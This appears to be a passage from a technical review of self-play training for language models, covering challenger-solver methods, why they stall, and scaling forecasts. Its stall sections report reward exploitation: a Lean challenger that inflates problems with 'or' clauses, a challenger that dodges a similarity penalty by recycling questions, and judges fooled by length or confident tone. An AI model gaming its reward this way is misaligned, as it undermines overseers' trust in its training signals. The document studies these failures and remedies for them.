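Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used a single model as both challenger and solver. It set itself programming puzzles, and the programming language Python acted as the verifier. A round might go as follows:

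1. The program shows the model a few of its earlier puzzles and asks for a different one. The model writes a short program that squares a number and adds up the digits, and chooses 12 as the input.
2. Python runs the program. Since 12² is 144, the output is 9. Python rejects the puzzle if the program crashes, uses certain risky packages or gives a different output when run again.
3. The model, now acting as solver, receives the program and the input and tries several times to predict the output.
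4. Python compares each prediction with 9. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one −0.5 and a badly formatted one −1.
5. The challenger's reward depends on how often the solver succeeded. If six of eight attempts were correct, the success rate is 0.75 and the challenger earns 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. It earns nothing if every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed.
6. Training uses both sets of rewards to adjust the same network, and the valid puzzle joins the store of examples.

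In a second type of puzzle, the solver receives the program and the output and must find an input that produces it. Python accepts 3 as well as 12, because 3² also gives 9. In a third type, the solver receives examples of inputs and outputs and must write the program, which Python then tests on examples the solver has not seen.

The model can be wrong about the answer to its own puzzle without harming the training, because running the code gives the correct answer. People start the store with a single program that returns its input unchanged. "Zero data" in the title refers only to this stage of training, since the model had already learned from human text and code.

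### Why difficulty near one half

A solver that always succeeds or always fails gets no learning signal, which is another case of disengagement. Suppose instead that it succeeds with probability *p*, and that success earns 1 and failure 0. The average reward is *p*, so a success is 1 − *p* above average and a failure is *p* below it. The average squared difference, or variance, is

*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*)

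This is the same expression that measured the learning signal between players with Elo ratings, and it peaks when *p* is one half. If the solver gets a problem right 90% of the time and makes ten attempts, there is also a 35% chance that all ten succeed and the solver learns nothing from them.

The two best-documented challenger-solver methods are based on this reasoning but use different formulas. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) rewards the challenger with 1 − 2|*p* − ½|, which also peaks at one half. Zhao and colleagues use 1 − *p*, except when *p* is 0 or 1.

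| Success rate *p* | *p*(1 − *p*) | R-Zero | Absolute Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues' reward is highest for puzzles that the solver almost never gets right, although they describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. Rewarding such hard puzzles may do little harm when Python has confirmed that they have answers. Without that check, the same reward could favour broken questions.

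SPIRAL needs no separate reward for difficulty, because playing against a copy keeps the chance of winning near one half.

### How self-made puzzles compare with human ones

Zhao and colleagues tested their models on three sets of programming problems and six sets of math problems. Their best 7-billion-parameter model averaged 50.4, while the best earlier model trained on problems that people had collected averaged 48.6. These two models started from different versions of Qwen2.5, so the next table compares models that started from the same version.

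| Starting model | Before training | Best result with human-collected problems | Absolute Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 40.2 | 44.3 | 50.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 20.5 | 19.2 |

Training on self-made puzzles did better in one of three cases. The competing models also trained mostly on either programming or mathematics, which put them at a disadvantage when Zhao and colleagues averaged the scores for the two. In mathematics alone, the best Absolute Zero model in the table scored 39.1, compared with 41.6 for the competing model that started from Qwen2.5-7B and trained on 57,000 mathematics problems.

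The transfer from programming to mathematics is more impressive, though the headline comparison again overstates the method's advantage. Absolute Zero raised mathematics scores by 10.9 points when training started from Qwen2.5-7B and by 15.2 when it started from the coding version, while six models trained on human-collected programming problems gained only 0.65 on average. Four of those six started from a version of Qwen that already scored 37.0 in mathematics and had less room to improve. The two that started from the coding version gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, still far less than Absolute Zero's 15.2.

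Larger models gained more. The overall average rose by 5.7 points for a coding model with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 for one with 7 billion and 13.2 for one with 14 billion. On tests resembling the training puzzles, the two larger models were still improving after 200 steps, while the smallest appeared to have levelled off.

### Training on a majority vote

R-Zero starts with two copies of the same model, a challenger and a solver, and trains them separately. It has no verifier, so the solver answers each of the challenger's questions ten times, and the most common answer counts as correct. If five answers are 12, three are 15 and two are 20, the solver trains to answer 12, even if 12 is wrong. The *p* in R-Zero's reward is therefore the share of answers that match the most common one, here one half.

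In each round, the challenger trains first while the solver stays fixed. The challenger then writes 8,000 questions, and the program keeps those on which three to seven of the solver's ten answers agree. The solver then trains on these questions. A penalty for similar questions stops the challenger from repeating one successful type. When Huang and colleagues removed the penalty, the average mathematics score of Qwen3-4B-Base after three rounds fell from 49.1 to 45.8.

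Huang and colleagues also trained a solver on questions from an untrained challenger. This separates the benefit of practising on any self-written questions from the benefit of a challenger that adapts. The table gives averages over seven mathematics tests and includes their own runs of Absolute Zero.

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 48.6 |
| Questions from an untrained challenger | 45.0 | 52.1 |
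| Absolute Zero | 46.4 | 52.7 |
| R-Zero, three rounds | 49.9 | 53.7 |

Training on problems from an untrained challenger produced about a third of R-Zero's gain with the smaller model and two thirds with the larger one. An adapting challenger therefore helped in both cases, but much of the improvement did not depend on it. R-Zero practised mathematics and Absolute Zero practised programming, so R-Zero's lead does not show that voting on answers is better than checking them.

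Most of the gain came in the first round of training. The project page for *R-Zero* gives the smaller model's average score as 42.6 before training and 48.1, 48.4 and 49.1 after the first, second and third rounds. Further training eventually made the model worse.

For comparison, Huang and colleagues trained the smaller model on mathematics problems with human-supplied answers. It averaged 50.6 on the same seven tests, slightly above R-Zero's 49.9, though in another of their comparisons both scored about 49. Training with R-Zero first and then on the human-labelled problems gave a score 2.35 points higher than training on the human-labelled problems alone. On this evidence, self-written questions worked about as well as human-labelled ones, and using both worked best.

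The model also improved outside mathematics, though by less than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract reports a gain of 7.54 points on general reasoning, but that figure matches an average on the project page that includes mathematics. Without mathematics, the paper's results show a gain of 4.8 points, from 26.3 to 31.2. Even this smaller gain depends on how the researchers scored the untrained model. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the untrained model scored 37.4 on the project page and 50.6 in the later paper, which reduces the gain on that test from 14.2 points to 4.9.

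Scores from different papers are even harder to compare. Before any further training, Qwen3-4B-Base scores 38.2 on a set of mathematics problems called Minerva in the R-Zero paper and 29.4 in the SPIRAL paper.

### Documents, judges and small worlds

A challenger with no information beyond the solver's may have trouble generating questions about anything new. In *SPICE* (2025), the challenger therefore generates its questions and reference answers from a large collection of documents. The method reportedly improves performance in mathematics and general reasoning more than earlier self-play without documents did. It also uses far more outside material than Absolute Zero, though nobody has to write questions from that material.

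*SCOPE* (2026) extends this to tasks with no single correct answer. The challenger writes a task from a document, and the program produces a rubric for marking the solver's attempts. A judge that started as a copy of the same base model applies the rubric, and the solver trains on tasks whose average mark falls between two limits. The judge does not change during training, so the solver cannot directly shift the standard. But the judge may miss the same errors that the solver originally missed, which makes it a weaker check than running code.

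In *SPADE* (2026), a single model writes small environments as computer programs, then learns to act in them. The reward for designing an environment combines a measure of difficulty with an estimate of regret based on hints, which is related to the regret that PAIRED used to choose mazes. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) reports that *SPADE* also keeps past environments to guide the design of new ones. That paper's own method records why the solver keeps making certain errors and writes new questions about those causes.

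Other variants train models to use tools. Agent0 rewards its challenger partly for tasks that require tool calls, but still relies on majority votes for the answers. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains models to search for information without any collected training questions, and reports results that match or exceed those of strong baselines trained on human-supplied questions.

The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) concludes that this kind of training works remarkably well where a program can check the answers, as in formal theorem proving. It also describes an older method, SPIN, in which a model trains against its own previous version. The model provably converges to the distribution of its training data, which is a fixed target like a GAN's.

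### When choosing problems provably helps

Rajaraman and colleagues determine how much a learner can gain just by choosing its problems well, which the experiments do not show. Their learner has a verifier and chooses from a fixed collection of problems. They prove one result for learning from a teacher's demonstrations and another for reinforcement learning, where no teacher is available.

The learner starts with a reference model that produces the correct reasoning for each problem with a probability of at least 1/*C*. If *C* is 1,000, the model may need about a thousand attempts to find one correct solution. Ordinary training may need that many on every problem, so the total number of attempts grows in proportion to *dC*/ε, where *d* is again the complexity of the class of models and ε is the accepted error rate. A learner that chooses its problems needs about *dC* + *d*/ε attempts. The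 table gives both totals as multiples of *d* for *C* = 1,000, leaving out slowly growing factors.

| Accepted error rate | Without choosing | With choosing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 1,010 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 1,100 |
| 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |

The learner needs less computation because it runs the computationally demanding search on only a few problems. As in the version with a teacher, it trains a series of models and combines their answers by vote. Each new model has to be right on only three quarters of the problems selected for it. Checking the earlier models' answers takes only one attempt per model on each problem. The learner then favours problems on which one more correct vote is most likely to change the final result. It gives little weight to problems that most models already solve, or to those with so few correct votes that one more would hardly matter. This resembles the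 challenger's preference for borderline problems, but the learner's preference follows from a proof.

Like the result on demonstrations, the guarantee for reinforcement learning assumes that some model in the class answers every problem correctly. It has three other main conditions:

- Each problem has a single correct answer.
- The verifier makes no mistakes.
- The reference model has some chance of producing the correct reasoning on nearly every problem.

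The result holds without assumptions about how hard the problems are or how they vary. But choosing problems does not reduce the number the learner must have available, which still grows as *d*/ε. The result also covers only the final answer. In the version with a teacher, Rajaraman and colleagues show that the saving disappears if the learner must reproduce the whole chain of reasoning.

This theory doesn't cover R-Zero, which has no verifier, or any other method that invents its own problems. The sequel by Rajaraman and colleagues covers one narrow kind of invention, cutting a long computation into pieces. In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) study another kind, in which one model proposes theorems and a second proves them. They represent theorems as points in a network and link those with similar meanings, so that the prover can advance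 from theorems it can prove to nearby ones. The proposer tends to produce complicated theorems that aren't fundamental, and Chen and Li suggest a way to make it cover the network more evenly.

### Use by the large laboratories

None of these works reports that a frontier laboratory trained a released flagship model this way in 2026. Laboratories do not publish all their methods, so the lack of such a report is weak evidence about how common the practice is.

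The closest thing to such a disclosure is an experiment from Meta. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by having it play a competitive game against itself, with no added data. They report that it became better at following instructions and improved more than models trained on collected data. The model has 3 billion parameters and had already learned to follow instructions, so the experiment shows that Meta has studied the approach but doesn't show that Meta uses it for its largest models.

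## Why language-model self-play stalls

R-Zero's early gains did not last. In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) ran the method for five rounds on Qwen3-4B-Base. The model's average on seven mathematics tests peaked at 49.1 after the third round and fell to 42.9 by the fifth, almost back to the 42.6 it scored before training. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the method for fifteen rounds. Accuracy on 500 held-out problems peaked at 43.0% in round 4 and ended at 28.9%. Performance rose, levelled off and then declined under all six training methods they followed for fifteen rounds.

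Researchers have blamed stalls in language-model self-play on repeated questions, solvers that stop exploring, badly designed rewards and wrong answers. Fixing one of these problems may not help with another.

### Questions that only look new

R-Zero penalises its challenger for writing similar questions, but it compares each question only with others in the same batch, and only by their wording. The challenger can avoid the penalty by reusing a question from an earlier round. It can also turn a puzzle about chickens and rabbits into one about cars and wheels that needs the same calculation.

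Li and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether each new question was equivalent to any of the three most similar earlier ones. The share of repeats rose from 71% to 84% during training. The batch penalty fell over the same period, which on its own would have suggested that the questions were becoming more varied.

R-Diverse stores questions from every round and penalises the challenger for writing similar ones. A coding model first turns each question into a short Python program with neutral variable names, so that the method compares programs instead of wording. Old questions also make up 30% of the solver's practice. After five rounds, the model averaged 52.6, compared with 49.6 without the penalty for resembling stored questions, 50.5 without the comparison of programs, and 51.2 without the old practice questions. The share of new questions that had an earlier equivalent fell only from 59%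 to 53%.

### Solvers that stop exploring

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. A model that gives two tokens a 50% chance each has an entropy of one bit, while one that splits them 99 to 1 has 0.08 bits. A solver with very low entropy gives nearly the same answer on every attempt, so it solves a given problem every time or never, and learns nothing in either case.

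Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, measured entropy while training models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with Absolute Zero. Entropy fell in both models, though less in a run of the smaller one that left the challenger role untrained. The researchers suggest that training both roles doubles the pressure on the shared network. But freezing the challenger also changes which questions the solver is trained on, and the experiment did not separate the two effects.

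They also gave trained and untrained models many attempts at each problem. The trained models did better with few attempts and the untrained ones did better with many, although the untrained models' advantage was not statistically significant. This suggests that self-play mostly made the models more likely to produce solutions they could already reach. Chae and colleagues argue that self-play cannot produce solutions beyond the starting model's reach.

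Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence that low entropy in the solver can halt a challenger, in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to prove 3,323 mathematical statements in Lean, a language whose compiler checks proofs. In each round, the challenger wrote a simpler related statement for every one the solver had not yet proved, and the solver tried each problem eight times. When they trained the solver with CISPO, a common type of reinforcement learning that compares attempts within a group, its entropy collapsed. Success rates clustered at zero and one, which earned the challenger no reward, so it stopped learning. The final result was about the same as with no challenger.

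A simpler rule avoided this by training the solver only on correct proofs of problems it solved at most half the time. Entropy then stayed stable over a long run.

### Challengers that exploit their reward

In the Lean experiment, the challenger received a higher reward for harder problems, as long as the solver proved them at least once, so it could do well by writing needlessly complicated statements. Without a check on quality, it began joining many alternatives with "or". More than 80% of its problems eventually took this form, compared with fewer than 10% of the original statements, and the conclusions of its problems grew to nearly ten times the original length. The challenger produced more solvable problems than before, but they helped the solver less with the original statements.

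Bailey and colleagues added a third copy of the model, the Guide, to score each problem for clarity and relevance to its target. They then fitted a curve to each run to estimate what share of the statements the solver would eventually prove.

| Challenger | Result |
|---|---|
| Sees unsolved statements, with Guide | estimated limit of 67.1% |
| Sees unsolved statements, no Guide | estimated limit of 65.5% |
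| Never trained | worse than both, but better than no challenger |
| Sees no unsolved statements, no Guide | no better than no challenger |

The Guide's benefit is modest, given that such estimates varied by about 1.1% when the researchers dropped half the data. Showing the challenger what the solver could not yet prove evidently mattered more. The untrained challenger failed instead because the solver soon mastered the kinds of problem it wrote. Freezing the challenger may preserve entropy, as in the Absolute Zero experiment, but it also limits what the solver can learn.

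With the Guide, the solver also proved almost 10% of the 1,346 statements that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved. The starting model may still set a limit, since it might have found the same proofs with enough attempts, but any such limit is well beyond what ordinary training reached.

### Wrong answers that reinforce themselves

R-Zero trains its solver on the solver's own majority answers. If the majority answer is wrong, training makes the solver more likely to give it again, so the next vote is less likely to correct the error.

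Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, report results that fit this explanation. When models trained repeatedly on their own answers, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score rose from 37.1 to 40.3 by the third round, and a 7-billion-parameter model's rose from 45.3 to 50.6. Further rounds brought little improvement or lowered the scores. Yu and colleagues suggest that label errors accumulated, but the curves alone don't show whether the cause was label errors, falling entropy or repeated questions.

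A model that replaces the vote as judge also makes errors. The same researchers tested nine judges on 150 comparisons in which length, formatting or a confident tone might mislead them. The judges averaged between 36% and 54% correct, no better than guessing between two answers. A written rubric raised this to between 64% and 84%. The cases were deliberately difficult, but a solver in training may find similar ones if they earn it reward.

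The obvious remedy is to check answers with something outside the model. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* ranks checks from formal verifiers down to a model's evaluation of its own answers, and reports that stronger checks are associated with stronger demonstrated improvement.

Performance can collapse even when the grader is correct. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a fixed set of programming tasks graded by an outside program. The share it solved at the first attempt rose from 25% to 81% within 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. This was a single run, but shorter runs with several random seeds showed the same rise and fall. The decline can't be explained by the model setting its own problems or judging its own answers, because it did neither. Lin thinks training first strengthened useful habits, then narrowed the model's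 behavior to brittle ones.

### Filtering tasks or changing rewards

*Survive or Collapse* (2026) separates the choice of which challenger tasks enter training from the choice of how to reward the solver on them. In its experiments, a strict filter on tasks kept training stable under every reward, including one that measured only whether the solver's answers agreed with each other. Without the filter, no reward kept training stable.

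Giving the challenger access to correct answers even made things worse when the solver was still rewarded for agreement among its own answers. The challenger then supplied clean tasks, on which the solver's answers converged fastest, whether or not they were right. Checking one role against external information may therefore be harmful if the other role's reward still depends on its own outputs.

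A small test by Chae and colleagues is also evidence against relying on rewards. They changed Absolute Zero's challenger reward to favour problems that the solver gets right half the time, in line with the theory of learning signals. Entropy hardly changed, and final accuracy fell by 2%.

Filtering questions does not always prevent a decline. R-Zero discards questions on which the solver's answers agree too much or too little, yet its performance still declined. The filter measures only how much the answers agree, so it cannot detect a wrong majority answer or a question from an earlier round.

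### Learnable information

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, try to give a single explanation for these failures. The challenger, the solver and any judge made from the same model all draw on what its weights already contain, so without outside input they cannot add information in the ordinary sense. They can still make existing information easier to learn, because some problems are much easier to set than to solve. For example, multiplying two large primes is much easier than recovering them from the product.

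How much a model can learn from data depends on the model as well as the data. Liu and colleagues use a measure called epiplexity, which looks for the shortest total description of a dataset that a model of limited size and computing time can give. That description has two parts:

total length = length of the model + data left unexplained by the model

The first part, epiplexity, is the reusable structure that the model has to absorb. Trivial questions have little structure and leave little unexplained. Questions far too hard for the solver look like noise, so they have little structure and leave much unexplained. Useful questions lie between these extremes.

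When Liu and colleagues trained a model on the three kinds of puzzle from Absolute Zero, this measure fluctuated between rounds instead of rising. They propose improving the challenger and judge along with the solver, increasing the model's size or thinking time, and having the model seek outside information suited to its current weaknesses. They did not test whether these changes prolong progress, and they acknowledge that the measure is new and that learnable structure may be useless for the task.

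Wang and colleagues use a simpler measure that a developer can track during training. After each round, they train a small language model on that round's questions and answers, then test how well it predicts the next round's. Let *P* be the distribution of the old data and *Q* that of the new. If the small model has learned *P* exactly, the information gain is

gain = KL(*Q*, *P*) + H(*Q*) − H(*P*)

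H is entropy, and KL measures how far the new distribution is from the old one. Suppose there are only two kinds of question, A and B.

| Previous round | New round | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
| half A, half B | half A, half B | 0 |
| half A, half B | all A | 0 |
| 90% A, 10% B | 10% A, 90% B | 2.5 |
| 10% A, 90% B | 90% A, 10% B | 2.5 |

A gain near zero is a sensible warning in the first two cases, since the new round contains nothing unfamiliar. But a challenger that alternated between the last two mixtures would score 2.5 bits every round, because the measure compares each round only with the one before it. Judging a self-play agent only against its predecessor has the same weakness. Random text would also score highly, although it contains nothing to learn.

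In the fifteen-round experiments, the measure was still useful as an early warning. It fell below a tenth of its first-round value one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping after two low rounds in a row raised average final accuracy across the six methods from 39.0 to 46.3, within a point of the average from choosing the best round in hindsight.

### Cycling or collapse

Li and colleagues describe R-Zero's repeated questions as "mode cycling", and of the reported failures this is the closest to cycling in the strict sense. But the share of repeats could also rise because the challenger settled on a few kinds of question. To establish cycling, researchers would have to show that a kind of question disappeared and later came back.

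R-Zero's solver appears to have narrowed rather than cycled. Wang and colleagues found that between rounds 4 and 15, the average number of different correct solutions in eight attempts at a problem fell from 2.6 to 1.4, and the share of problems with at least one correct solution fell from 75.4% to 55.6%. If the solver were cycling, we would expect it to recover some of its lost skills. Convoluted Lean problems and wrong majority votes are a different kind of failure, in which the reward itself favours the wrong output.

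Liu and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026), the slides for their paper, that challenger-solver training is not real self-play because it is not zero-sum and has no Nash equilibrium. The first point means the recurrence theorem for zero-sum games does not apply, though learners can also cycle in games that are not zero-sum. The second point is too strong, since such games can have Nash equilibria.

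A version of the matches between generations can help here. Li and colleagues tested solvers from every round of R-Diverse on 200 questions from each round, grading them against GPT-4o's answers. The table shows some of the results.

| Questions from | Untrained solver | Solver after round 1 | After round 3 | After round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 47.5% | 55.0% | 58.5% | 60.5% |
| Round 3 | 46.5% | 47.5% | 51.5% | 56.5% |
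| Round 5 | 39.0% | 41.0% | 43.0% | 50.5% |

Each new challenger was trained to write questions that the solver would answer correctly about half the time, so solvers' scores on questions from their own round stayed flat. The full rows of the table show that later solvers did better on old questions and that later questions were harder, which is evidence against cycling in R-Diverse. With 200 questions, differences of a few points may be due to chance. The same table for R-Zero would show more directly what went wrong there.

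The right remedy depends on why self-play stalls. A store of old questions can stop a challenger from returning to them, but it does not correct wrong labels. R-Diverse stores the solver's majority answers along with the questions and trains on them again, including any that are wrong.

### How far the remedies extended progress

| Remedy | Length of test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of past questions, compared as programs | 5 rounds | 52.6, against 42.9 for R-Zero |
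| Stopping early and favouring unfamiliar data | stopped by a rule | 53.6, against 50.2 with neither |
| Adding outside data after stopping | one further phase | a further 2.1 points |
| Proof checker, unsolved targets and Guide | 200 rounds | estimated limit 7% above ordinary reinforcement learning |

The first three rows give averages on mathematics tests for the same 4-billion-parameter model. R-Diverse was still improving in round five, but it was one of the six methods that eventually declined in the fifteen-round experiments. Its memory therefore seems to have delayed the decline without preventing it. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the average rose from 55.4 to 56.5 between rounds three and five, even though the score on one set of competition problems fell from 17.7 to 12.2, below that of the untrained model.

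Outside data helped most when Wang and colleagues chose samples that were unfamiliar to the solver and resembled its errors. This supports choosing data to suit the model's weaknesses, but it does not show how many more rounds such data could sustain. Methods such as SPICE take their questions from documents, but Liu and colleagues argue that a fixed collection of documents will also eventually run out of useful material.

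The Lean experiment lasted longest, and a verifier checked every proof. Its 7-billion-parameter solver eventually proved more of the statements than a 671-billion-parameter model did with four attempts per statement. However, the solver's score counts every training statement it had ever proved, so the score can never fall and does not measure performance on new problems. The share of statements proved within eight attempts, which measures current ability, also rose steadily, and this is evidence against widespread forgetting. Another limitation is that the researchers wrote the Guide's instructions after noting faults in problems from a long trial run.

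Lin's programming experiments trained a 7-billion-parameter model on tasks it did not set itself. After ten successive runs, each stopped near its peak, the model solved 22.2% of tasks, compared with 11.8% under plain training. Changing the learning rule to GRPO, which R-Zero also uses, gave 20.7%. But the model still lost about 17 points between the peak and the end of each run, so GRPO did not prevent the collapse.

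None of these experiments trained a solver against a population of past challengers, or a challenger against past solvers. R-Diverse stores old questions, which is similar to a hall of fame for tasks, but its challenger still writes questions only for the latest solver. A population might help if the two roles cycle, but would be less likely to help if all the stored models shared the same wrong answers.

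The trained models had at most 8 billion parameters, and most runs were short. R-Diverse, for example, ran for five rounds, each with five updates to the challenger and fifteen to the solver, for a total of 100 updates. Larger models may judge their own answers better and write more varied questions, or they may find faults in a reward sooner. Bailey and colleagues expect their method to work better with a larger challenger, but they tested only one size.

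## Predicting capability gains from self-play and multi-agent training

Forecasting what longer runs and larger models will achieve requires extrapolating from small experiments. Researchers have made precise forecasts of how well an agent will play a game with fixed rules, and have checked them. They have had much less success predicting when agents will discover a new kind of play, such as using ramps in hide-and-seek, or how much the training will help with other tasks.

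### Strength within a fixed game

A scaling law is a formula that links performance to resources such as computing power. Researchers fit it to small training runs and use it to predict larger ones. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The best agents gained about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used for training, until they reached perfect play.

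Jones used boards from 3×3 to 9×9, and results on the smaller boards predicted results on the larger ones. Adding one cell to each side of the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about seven. If that pattern continued, an 11×11 board would need about 49 times as much compute as a 9×9 board.

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found a similar pattern in Connect Four and in Pentago, where players try to line up five pieces and rotate a quarter of the board after each move. If agents *i* and *j* train with compute *C*ᵢ and *C*ⱼ, and each has the best network size for its budget, the expected score of *i* is

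*E* = 1/(1 + (*C*ⱼ/*C*ᵢ)^α)

The exponent α was 0.55 in both games. If one agent trains with ten times as much compute as the other, the ratio of their strengths is 10^0.55, or about 3.5, so the agent with more compute has an expected score of 3.5/4.5, or 78%. This is equivalent to an Elo advantage of 400 × 0.55 = 220 points.

| Game | Exponent | Score with twice the compute | Score with ten times the compute | Compute advantage needed to score 90% |
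|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four and Pentago | 0.55 | 59% | 78% | 54 times |
| Highest random number wins | 1 | 67% | 91% | 9 times |
| Hex | about 1.3 | 71% | 95% | 5 to 6 times |

The middle row describes players with no skill, who draw one random number per unit of compute and compare their highest. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), which measures language-model agents as they work on a task, uses this kind of independent sampling as a reference because it gains exactly 400 Elo points for each tenfold increase in compute. Elo rose faster with compute than this in Hex and more slowly in the other two games. Neumann and Gros could not explain the difference, but they suggest that it may come from the games or from Jones varying the depth of the networks as well as their width. A forecaster therefore cannot apply an exponent from one game to another.

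Elo ratings also assume the game is transitive, as Jones acknowledges. Neumann and Gros checked for bias by rating their Connect Four agents only against players built from a program that solves the game. The exponent for network size hardly changed, which is good evidence that the agents had become stronger and not just better at beating each other. Nobody can run this check in full-sized Go or StarCraft II, because no program has solved either game.

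### Where the laws fail

The laws of Jones and of Neumann and Gros stop applying near perfect play, where no improvement is left to predict. They can also fail earlier. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) reports that in checkers and in Oware, a West African game of sowing and capturing seeds, larger networks played worse beyond a certain size. Oware agents trained with other settings became stronger still, so the decline was not caused by reaching perfect play.

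Neumann and Gros trace the problem to the way these games end. Captures empty the board, so many games finish in the same few positions, which then appear very often in the training data. The largest Oware networks kept improving at predicting these endings but partly forgot the openings they had learned. This hurts play because mistakes in the opening do more damage, whereas search can easily work out the endings. The explanation is incomplete, since removing the late positions from training did not solve the problem.

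The most careful test of extrapolation comes from agents trained without opponents. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents on Starpilot, a shooting game, and Craftax, an exploration and survival game. They converted scores into Elo ratings by counting the higher of two agents' scores on the same level as a win. At ten times the compute used for the fit, the predictions were off by about 40 points, too high in one game and too low in the other. At a hundred times the compute, they were about 80 points too high in both. Going by the fitted slopes, these agents performed as if they had trained with less than half the compute they used.

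An error of that size is tolerable for many purposes, but Zheng and colleagues doubt that a single law holds in every environment. The average score, which most researchers report, was much harder to extrapolate than Elo.

### Two curves that fit the same data

For language models, forecasters have to decide whether a rising curve will level off. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-shaped curve, in which the share of problems solved approaches a ceiling. Others fit a straight line, which has no ceiling, against the logarithm of compute. The invented scores below follow one curve of each kind.

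| Compute | S-shaped curve with a ceiling of 60 | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| 1 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 53.3 | 53.3 |
| 4 | 56.0 | 56.7 |
| 16 | 58.8 | 63.3 |
| 128 | 59.8 | 73.3 |

Somebody with data only up to a compute of 2 could not tell the curves apart. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same difficulty with real models, though these were trained on collected problems rather than through self-play. Both curves fitted the first 200 training steps almost perfectly. By step 350, at nearly twice the compute, a model trained on mathematics had stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and programming had begun to level off. Optimists and sceptics can therefore both cite an excellent fit, and doubling the compute may not show who is right.

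The choice of measure can also create a ceiling. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) prove in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that on any measure with an upper limit, a developer whose compute grows slowly eventually catches up with one whose compute grows faster. On many measures without a limit, the gap never closes. They class game performance as unlimited, but Connect Four ratings stop rising at perfect play. In a harder game, a straight line on an Elo chart does not show how far away perfect play is.

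### New strategies and transfer

No published forecast appears to have correctly predicted both a new strategy and how much training would produce it. Even Baker and colleagues did not foresee box surfing in the hide-and-seek world they had built. Less specific forecasts have done better. After the first successful attacks on KataGo, anyone who predicted that a newly trained attacker would find some weakness in each defended program was right about all three defences, but could not have known from that prediction what the weaknesses would be.

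Strength curves are little help in predicting new capabilities. Jones had wondered whether sudden jumps in Hex ratings would show that an agent had grasped a key idea, but the ratings rose smoothly. In Craftax, Zheng and colleagues found that as agents learned to reach an underground level, they stopped fighting enemies, which they had learned to do well. During this change, a smaller network temporarily did better than a larger one. Zheng and colleagues explained the reversal afterward by studying which tasks the agents completed.

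With language models, even identifying a new strategy is hard. Cheng and colleagues compared a model's answers to 240 questions before and after training on mathematics. The average number of different approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used an approach missing from the untrained model's 16 attempts. Some of those approaches may have been rare rather than new, and more attempts by the untrained model might have produced them.

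Transfer to other tasks is no easier to predict. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other got worse. *Stratagem* (2026) warns that models trained on games may learn tricks, such as "King beats Queen", that are useless outside the game.

Training on a wider range of games may help. *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write 26 new two-player games. A second model programmed each game independently from the same rules, and the researchers rejected the game if the two versions ever differed on an outcome. A small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, first learned from games a larger model played against itself, then trained by self-play. The table gives its average score on 13 reasoning tests.

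| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5 |
| Imitating the larger model on three existing games | 60.6 |
| Imitating the larger model on reasoning problems that are not games | 60.8 |
| Imitating the larger model on the enlarged set of games | 62.5 |
| The same, followed by self-play | 64.9 |

Li and colleagues report that transfer increased with the number of game families, the closest thing to a trend that a forecaster could extend. But expanding the set beyond the three existing games added only 1.9 points. Self-play accounted for 2.4 points of the 19.4-point total gain, so a forecaster who credited the whole gain to self-play would overestimate its effect about eightfold.

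### What the optimists and sceptics claim

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by David Silver and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, makes the best-known optimistic case. They argue that useful human data is running out and cannot take a system beyond what people already know. They expect agents to learn mostly from long streams of their own experience, with rewards based on measurable effects in the world instead of human opinion. Their leading example is DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and generated 100 million more. They concede that earlier game-playing programs never moved from closed problems with exact rewards to open-ended problems with vague ones. Their forecast therefore depends more on finding new environments and rewards than on finding better opponents.

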